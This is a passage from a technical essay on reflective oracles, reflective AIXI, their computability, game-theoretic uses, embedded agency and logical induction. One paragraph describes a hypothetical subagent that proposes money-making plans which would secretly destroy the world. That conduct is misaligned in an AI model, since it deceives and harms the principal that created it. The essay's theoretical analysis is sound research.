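Conversely, if we could solve consistent guessing, we could build a reflective oracle without backtracking. Suppose the search has to choose between two extensions, $A$ and $B$, and at least one of them begins an endless chain. We write a program that explores the descendants of both and outputs 0 if it exhausts those of $A$ first, or 1 if it exhausts those of $B$ first. If only $A$ is a dead end, the program outputs 0, so a consistent guess must also be 0, and we choose $B$. If neither is a dead end, the program loops, and either guess leads to an acceptable choice. With more than two extensions, we compare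 the winner with the next one, as the one-query agent does with its actions. Finding some reflective oracle is therefore exactly as hard as consistent guessing.

The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem, according to the post of that title. A comment on the post gives the standard name for its level of difficulty, the PA degrees, after Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. Anything that solves the consistent guessing problem can also compute a model of those axioms, and vice versa.

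The comment also identifies the general result behind the title, the low basis theorem. The theorem applies to any infinite tree that has finitely many branches at each point and that a program can check, such as the tree of tables that pass the test. Every such tree has an infinite path for which the halting problem for machines that use the path is no harder than the ordinary halting problem. So there is a reflective oracle with this property, which is stronger than limit-computability.

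### Comparison with Solomonoff induction and AIXI

If the oracle is limit-computable, the completed probabilities of every machine that uses it are also limit-computable. Wyeth and colleagues conclude that, with such an oracle, reflective AIXI's class of environments includes every estimable environment and only limit-computable ones.

The class is strictly larger than the estimable one. It contains environments that ignore the agent's actions and follow the reflective predictor's forecasts, which can't be estimable, by Putnam's argument. The class is also strictly smaller than the limit-computable one. The sequence whose $n$th bit is 1 if program $n$ halts and 0 otherwise is limit-computable but not in the class, because a machine that produced it would solve the halting problem.

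Ordinary Solomonoff predictions are at the same level. Leike and Hutter report that the probability of the next bit is limit-computable but not lower semicomputable. Leaving out all the programs that eventually stop producing output would make the predictor a probability measure, up to a constant factor. But for at least some programming languages, the resulting predictions are no longer limit-computable, because computing them requires knowing which programs produce output forever. The reflective predictor is also a probability measure, but it avoids this problem by giving looping programs arbitrary completions.

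The oracle makes a bigger difference with AIXI. Leike and Hutter hold that any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit-computable, since otherwise it could not guide practical research. AIXI's original definition counts only futures in which the environment keeps producing observations forever. Under this definition, even an approximately optimal version isn't limit-computable when rewards are discounted over an infinite future. A recursive definition, like the value formula given earlier, also counts rewards that arrive before the environment stops, which makes approximately optimal versions limit-computable.

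| Agent, with an infinite future | Exactly optimal | Within a fixed $\varepsilon$ of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| **Knows its computable environment** | Limit-computable | Computable |
| **AIXI, original definition** | Not limit-computable | Not limit-computable |
| **AIXI, recursive definition** | Left open by the proved bounds | Limit-computable |
| **Reflective AIXI, limit-computable oracle** | Limit-computable | Limit-computable |

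The negative results in the second row hold for a particular choice of programming language. With the recursive definition, Leike and Hutter prove that exact optimality is not limit-computable in some of the environments AIXI considers, but they do not prove this for AIXI's own mixture.

Reflective AIXI can be exactly optimal because it never has to find out whether two actions are tied. Its probability of taking an action is the probability that the oracle answers 1 to a certain query, and the search converges to that probability whether or not there is a tie. Reflective AIXI uses a different class of hypotheses from ordinary AIXI, with the oracle assigning any probability left unassigned because a machine might not halt, so this is not an easier way to compute ordinary AIXI's actions.

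Leike and colleagues seem optimistic in taking limit-computability as a sign that practical methods could follow from their results. Only the agent's probabilities for a given history converge, and only if the search runs forever. An agent that has to act now must use the current table, which may contain mistakes of any size, and the theorems about equilibria and learning don't cover how well it would do.

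### Oracles with a time limit

*Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles*, a short post, proposes an oracle that only has to be right about machines that finish quickly enough. The obvious way to define one is to include a number $n$ in each query and require correct answers about machines whose running time is at most some polynomial in $n$.

The post explains why this fails. A machine can simulate a slow program for $n$ steps and, if the program hasn't finished, query the oracle about itself with $2^n$ in place of $n$. Writing down $2^n$ takes only about $n$ steps, so the machine stays within its limit. If $n$ starts at 10, it grows to 1,024 and then to $2^{1024}$, a number with 309 digits. The oracle would have to give the right answer about any program that halts, however slow, which is the consistent guessing problem that no program can solve.

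The remedy is to set one limit at the start that applies to every machine in a chain of queries. Only finitely many queries are then short enough to matter, so according to the post, consistent answers should exist and a program should be able to find them. If a machine exceeds the limit, the oracle may give any answer.

Even with this limit, the oracle would be powerful. One theorem in the post concerns problems that need little memory but may take a very long time. To solve one, a machine performs a few steps, then queries the oracle about a second machine that continues from there, which does the same, and so on. The last machine just outputs the result, so the oracle must be right about it, and therefore about the machine before it, and so on back to the first.

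The other theorem concerns problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Suppose a solution is a string of 20 bits. A machine picks a 20-bit string at random and outputs 1 if the string is a solution. If a solution exists, the machine outputs 1 with probability at least $2^{-20}$, so one query at threshold $2^{-21}$ determines whether one exists.

The post describes its results as very preliminary. One commenter found the proof of the theorem about memory unclear. According to another comment, the existence proof isn't rigorous but can probably be made so. The post doesn't prove any upper bound on the power of such oracles.

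The post gives no running time either, but its theorem about memory implies that a polynomial-time program for the oracle would make it possible to solve, in polynomial time, every problem that needs only a polynomial amount of memory. One such problem is finding the winner from any position in the game Hex, on a board of any size. A complete table of answers would also be enormous, since about $2.5\times10^{30}$ strings of up to 100 bits could encode a query.

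The post suggests using such an oracle for a reflective version of AIXItl, but doesn't construct that version. AIXItl, Hutter's computable variant of AIXI, only considers programs up to length $l$ that take at most $t$ steps per decision. It needs roughly $t\cdot2^l$ steps per decision, so another AIXItl with the same limits is too slow to be one of the programs it considers. An agent that left most of its calculations to the oracle might stay within its own time limit.

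### Finite sets of queries

Uncomputability need not be a problem for a finite set of queries whose machines only make queries in the same set. If the machines also have a fixed limit on their running time, each machine's output probability is a polynomial in the oracle's answer probabilities, so standard algebraic methods can find consistent answers to any precision and confirm that they are correct. The main concern is then how long these methods take.

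This is closely related to the time it takes to find a Nash equilibrium, because Fallenstein and colleagues showed how to turn games into queries and such queries back into games. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved in 2006 that finding an approximate equilibrium is complete for a class of problems called PPAD. In a typical PPAD problem, the solver gets a description of a huge network of separate paths and loops, along with one end of a path, and has to find another end. Another end always exists, but following the path could take exponentially many steps. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon extended the result to two-player games.

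So a polynomial-time algorithm that gave consistent answers to every such set of queries would solve every problem in PPAD in polynomial time. No such algorithm for PPAD was known when these results appeared.

An approximate answer can be nearly correct about a machine's output probability or close to a reflective oracle's answer, and the first doesn't guarantee the second. Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.501, and the query's threshold is 0.5. A reflective oracle must answer 1, but an oracle that tolerates errors of 0.001 in the probability could answer 0 every time. For a one-query agent, this mistake lowers expected utility by at most 0.002. But other machines may depend on the answer itself, and for them the difference could be large.

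### Two searches can find different oracles

If two agents each run their own search, both searches converge to reflective oracles, but not necessarily to the same one. For the machine that outputs the oracle's answer about that machine, different reflective oracles can assign the value 0, 1/2 or 1. A search that tries small values first may settle on 0, while one that tries large values first may settle on 1. Numbering the queries differently can also change the result.

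The agents could then fail to coordinate, like the two players with different oracles in the coordination game. More computing time wouldn't help, because each search would only approximate its own oracle more closely.

The agents can avoid this by running the same search program, with the same list of queries and the same order of trying values. Both searches then converge to the same oracle. But if one agent has a faster computer, the two may have different tables when they have to act, and neither can tell whether its table has settled.

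### What every reflective oracle can compute

Wyeth and colleagues left open whether any measures besides the estimable ones are computable with every reflective oracle.

If a single machine produces the same measure with every reflective oracle, that measure is estimable. An ordinary program can go through the search tree level by level and estimate the machine's output probabilities under every table that has passed so far. Dead ends eventually drop out, and all the remaining tables lead to the same measure, so the estimates eventually agree to any precision we request.

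The question also allows a different machine for each oracle, and this case is harder to rule out. Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare, who proved the low basis theorem in 1972, also proved that for any uncomputable sequence, such a tree has an endless path that doesn't help to compute it. So for every sequence that no ordinary program can compute, some reflective oracle leaves it uncomputable. Their method seems to carry over from single sequences to probability measures. If so, the estimable measures are the only ones computable with every reflective oracle.

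## How well does the model fit an agent inside its world?

A reflective oracle lets an agent reason about a world that contains it. Real agents are inside their worlds in other ways too, which *Embedded Agency* explains with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he affects only through the controller and can hold entirely in his head. Emmy has no controller, because she lives in the world she is trying to change and her choices are events in it. Her world is larger than she is, so she can't store a complete model of it. She can reason about and improve herself. She is also made of the same sort of parts as everything around her, so the world can damage or alter her.

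AIXI resembles Alexei, while an agent with a reflective oracle resembles Emmy in how it reasons about itself and, to some extent, in how it copes with damage. But the agent has unlimited computing power, and its oracle isn't part of the world.

### Knowing your own choice

An agent's knowledge of itself can lead it to a bad decision. In the five-and-ten problem from *Embedded Agency*, an agent can take \$5 or \$10 and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own source code and searches for proofs about what each choice leads to. If it proved the statement "if I take \$5, I get \$5, and if I take \$10, I get nothing", it would take the \$5. The first half of the statement would then be true, and so would the second, because logic counts any "if" statement with a false condition as true. The agent can therefore prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, it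 can then prove the statement itself, so with enough time to search, it takes the \$5.

The one-query agent doesn't make this mistake. Its world program returns \$10 for one action and \$5 for the other, whichever action the agent takes, so the agent takes the \$10. But this works only because the modeler has marked where the agent's action enters the world, which is the boundary that Emmy lacks. Agents with a joint mixture over actions and observations don't need this mark to make predictions, but they can make a mistake like the proof-searching agent's. As on the island, they may wrongly expect a bad result from an action they never take.

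Even these agents are still partly separated from their world, because their histories alternate between actions and observations, and each agent knows which symbols are its own. The constructions of these and the other agents built on reflective oracles don't show how an agent could discover which parts of the world it controls.

### Damage and destruction

Agents that predict their own actions can cope with some damage, as the robot did when it learned to stay out of the contaminated room. Wyeth describes the general case with a corruption function, which takes the history and the action the agent selects and returns the action that actually happens. If a machine with the oracle can compute this function, the agent's predictions about its own faulty behavior converge to the truth.

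Some faults don't affect which action the agent should select. Suppose a fault swaps the agent's two actions 10% of the time, and the better action is worth 0.8 and the worse one 0.3. Selecting the better action is then worth $0.9\cdot0.8+0.1\cdot0.3=0.75$, and selecting the worse one is worth 0.35. The agent can therefore ignore the fault and select the action it wants to happen. This fails if the fault swaps the actions every time. Hardened AIXI, an earlier design by Wyeth and Hutter, handles that case too. At every step it recalculates which actions it selected in the past, so it can treat the fault as something the environment does to those actions.

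An agent's destruction is harder to represent. One natural way to describe an agent being crushed by a falling rock is a program that stops producing observations when the rock hits. But a reflective oracle completes this program like any other, so under this hypothesis observations and rewards continue in some arbitrary way. With some oracles, the crushed agent gets the highest possible reward forever. An agent that gave this hypothesis enough weight would walk under the rock. The modeler can instead describe death as an endless series of zero rewards, but the first program remains among the agent's hypotheses.

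### Joint AIXI and the rule it can fail to learn

The most direct way to put AIXI inside its world is to apply Solomonoff's mixture to the whole history, including the agent's actions. Researchers usually assumed, without proof, that this would fail, and that assumption motivated the work on reflective AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter studied this approach using an agent they call joint AIXI.

In their example, the agent picks 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the joint mixture never fully learns this rule. Infinitely often, it gives the correct reward a probability below some fixed number less than 1. If that number is 0.9, the mixture gives the first hundred such rewards a combined probability of at most $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003, and the combined probability falls toward zero as more of them occur. AIXI's usual mixture, which takes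 actions as inputs, does learn the rule, because the combined probability it gives the correct rewards stays above a fixed positive number however long the sequence is.

The proof adapts the result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about bits that repeat the bit before them. An adversary uses the mixture's own predictions to choose the actions. Joint AIXI might never act this way, and nobody knows whether it learns well from the actions it would actually take. Wyeth and Hutter also show that the mixture learns every deterministic environment, whatever the actions are, if we rescale its predictions at each step to add up to one.

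With a reflective oracle, the agent's actions come from a machine in its own class, so the usual convergence theorem covers the whole history. Kusum's theorem about partial rules applies even when an adversary chooses the actions. If an ordinary program can calculate the environment's probabilities, the environment counts as a rule that restricts observations and rewards but not actions, so the reflective predictor almost surely learns it. This guarantee covers only the actions that the agent takes, so the swimmer who never leaves the island may never learn what would happen if they did.

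Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI an "excellent (and perhaps underappreciated)" approach. Their main reason is that its choices are limit-computable with a suitable oracle, which nobody has shown for exact AIXI. They also discuss a more radical model by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, in which the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that runs the world. This model seems to capture every aspect of being inside a world, but it assumes so little that Wyeth and Hutter doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence.

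### The oracle is not in the world

*Embedded Agency* criticizes AIXI for having more computing power than its environment. Reflective oracles remove this difference by giving the environment the same power, so that other agents and inanimate objects can all be oracle machines. But the oracle itself is still outside the world and isn't on any machine's tape. An agent that reads its own source code finds an instruction to query the oracle, but no description of the oracle. A saboteur can delete that instruction, but nothing that happens in the world can damage the oracle or slow it down.

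No program can compute a reflective oracle, so if physics is computable, our world can't contain one and therefore can't contain reflective AIXI. Wyeth and colleagues point out that the convergence results should still hold if the true environment never uses the oracle, as long as that environment is in the class the agent considers. This covers a reflective agent studying ordinary surroundings, such as the weather, but not a computable world that includes the agent, because no such world exists.

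A better defense is that the oracle stands in for the way real agents imperfectly predict each other. When two people try to outguess each other, each can think through only a few rounds of what the other thinks before acting. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that reflective oracles may model how this recursion ends. They consider the model at least distantly plausible for humans because some reflective oracles are limit-computable, but they don't show that human reasoning comes close to any reflective oracle.

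### Must everyone share one oracle?

The results about games assume that all players use the same oracle, an assumption Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify. Meulemans and colleagues describe the result as "precomputed consistency". The oracle's answers come from a fixed point settled before play begins, so the players never have to reach agreement themselves. The reflective universal inductor has the same limitation.

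How much this matters depends on the game. In one-shot Matching Pennies, every reflective oracle makes one-query agents play heads half the time, so two players with different oracles still play the equilibrium. Different oracles cause trouble in games with several equilibria, such as the coordination game, where the main difficulty is choosing among them. The players could try to learn each other's behavior by observation, but a policy that uses one oracle may not be computable with another. In that case, the observing player has no grain of truth and no guarantee of learning.

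The assumption of a shared oracle is more natural for a single agent. When an agent predicts both itself and its surroundings, the same reasoning produces both predictions, so it makes sense for both to use one oracle. More speculatively, Wyeth and colleagues suggest that members of a common culture, or parts of one mind, might share an oracle. Drivers in one country, for example, agree on which side of the road to use, although either side would work.

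A shared oracle helps the parts of a mind predict each other, but it doesn't give them the same goals. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that wants to save the world and creates a subagent to make money for that goal. The subagent might propose plans that seem only to make money but would destroy the world. If the main agent had the subagent's code and a good model of the world, it could use the oracle to evaluate these plans. The theory doesn't explain how to build a subagent that wouldn't propose them.

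### Unlimited computation

Wyeth and Hutter's serious reservation about reflective AIXI is its unlimited computing power. Nate Soares's Heating Up game illustrates what this assumption leaves out. A box contains ten prizes. An agent may take one, or try to take all ten by cracking the box, which requires a very long calculation. A thermometer in the box destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat.

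Wyeth replies that a practical approximation of AIXI that controls its own computations could learn that hard computations produce heat. But an agent with a reflective oracle can look up the result of any calculation that finishes, however long it takes, and the model includes no heat or delay for these lookups. The agent would have no use for a calculator, scratch paper or a faster processor, so it is unclear, as Wyeth and Hutter say, how it would treat self-improvement.

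Unlimited computing power also hides the problem that the world is larger than the agent. Emmy can't fit even one complete hypothesis about her world in her head, but the oracle answers questions about programs of any length. Even when the reflective predictor learns only a partial rule, it averages over infinitely many programs, which Emmy couldn't do.

Wyeth defends studying agents with unlimited computation anyway. A full theory of limited agents would have to include a way to build one that runs efficiently on real machines, which is a lot to ask. Some problems, such as damage to an agent's code, also seem to have little to do with computing speed. But Wyeth admits that this approach might produce a "theory of nothing", because every agent in a world with limited computation is itself limited.

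We could treat the unlimited agent as a limit that real agents approach as their computing power grows, but the limit may depend on whose power grows faster. In Matching Pennies, if Even's power grows much faster than Odd's, Even can simulate any deterministic method Odd uses and win every round. Neither can do this if their power grows at the same rate, which is the case a reflective oracle models. Wyeth therefore recommends it for agents that reason about others of similar or lower intelligence, which leaves out agents that face someone much smarter.

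### Comparison with logical induction

Logical induction instead starts from limited computation. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and improves these probabilities over time. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, for example, that fact follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so ordinary probability theory requires anyone who is certain of the axioms to be certain of it too. An agent with a reflective oracle can meet this requirement by looking up the digit. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit should presumably give a 7 a probability of about 10%, which ordinary probability theory doesn't allow.

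The algorithm simulates a stock market. A share in a statement pays \$1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price is the statement's probability. Each day, a theorem prover settles a few more statements, and simulated traders buy and sell. The algorithm has to set prices so that no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the market kept pricing "this digit is a 7" at 15 cents for later and later digits of π, a trader could sell every time and profit without limit. So if no efficient method predicts these digits, the price has to approach 10 cents.

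The daily prices come from a fixed point, as a reflective oracle's answers do. Each trader's orders must change continuously with the prices, so Brouwer's theorem guarantees that at some prices the traders as a group cannot gain. They trade only finitely many statements on any one day, so a program can find close enough prices by brute force. The prices it finds on day $n$ let the traders gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars as a group, which adds up to less than \$1 over any number of days.

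Both theories handle self-reference in a similar way. Suppose that each day, the market trades a new statement saying that its own price that day will be below 80 cents. Traders would buy if the price were clearly lower, because the statement would be true, and sell if it were clearly higher, because the statement would be false. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price converges to 80 cents. A liar machine with threshold 0.8 likewise outputs 1 with probability 0.8. The oracle has to randomize to achieve this, whereas each day's market price is a definite number, so the statement about it is either true or false. But the price is so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it is on.

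A logical inductor also learns about its own beliefs. If its probability for a statement is well inside some range, it becomes nearly certain that the probability is in that range. It learns to trust its future beliefs too. Conditional on later giving a statement a probability above 95%, it now gives the statement a probability of at least about 95%. But these results hold only in the long run and for sequences of statements that a program can list efficiently, while a reflective oracle is right from its first answer.

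Logical induction handles machines that never halt better than reflective oracles do. A reflective oracle may give any answer about what such a machine outputs. A logical inductor can't always rule out that the machine will eventually halt, but it learns to assign a low probability to the machine halting within any time limit a program can calculate.

Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently, may improve very slowly, and isn't a method for making decisions. Although it is computable, it therefore doesn't replace reflective AIXI, which can choose optimal actions and play Nash equilibria.

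The reflective universal inductor is roughly halfway between the two approaches. Its machines have access only to a mixture's predictions, much as traders have access only to the market's prices. The limit on the machines' oracle calls serves the same purpose as the continuity requirement on traders' orders. But the mixture is still uncomputable, and the agents have no uncertainty about the oracle's answers.

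| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor | Logical inductor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who uses the predictions** | Any oracle machine | Machines that limit their calls in advance | Traders with polynomial-time strategies |
| **What the fixed point determines** | Answers about every machine | One mixture's predictions | One day's prices |
| **Computable** | No | No | Yes, but slow |
| **Planning** | Exact, over an infinite future | Approximate, over finitely many steps | None |

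### Present AI models

Meulemans and colleagues see a practical counterpart to their mixture in foundation models, the large neural networks behind current AI systems. These networks can also predict a single sequence that contains both their own actions and their observations. If developers train a network on records of agents that predict each other, it predicts directly and avoids the endless regress of simulating those agents. Letting the network reason step by step can improve its predictions, but this adds only computation, not new observations, so an ideal agent wouldn't need it.

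The ideal agent and a trained neural network differ mainly in how they learn. The ideal agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule over one unbroken history. Developers train a network by making many small adjustments on batches of separate episodes, and the network then adapts to its current context. Meulemans and colleagues say it is an open problem whether such training can produce reliable predictions in a world that keeps changing as other agents learn. They expect practical systems to lack a grain of truth, and they don't know how much this would hurt performance. Their convergence theorems also don't cover agents that choose actions by step-by-step reasoning.

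One suggestion is that many AI agents built on the same foundation model might coordinate with little communication, because similar agents tend to behave similarly. The foundation model would be the closest thing these agents have to a shared oracle. But unlike a reflective oracle, it could be wrong about what the agents will do once they act on its predictions.
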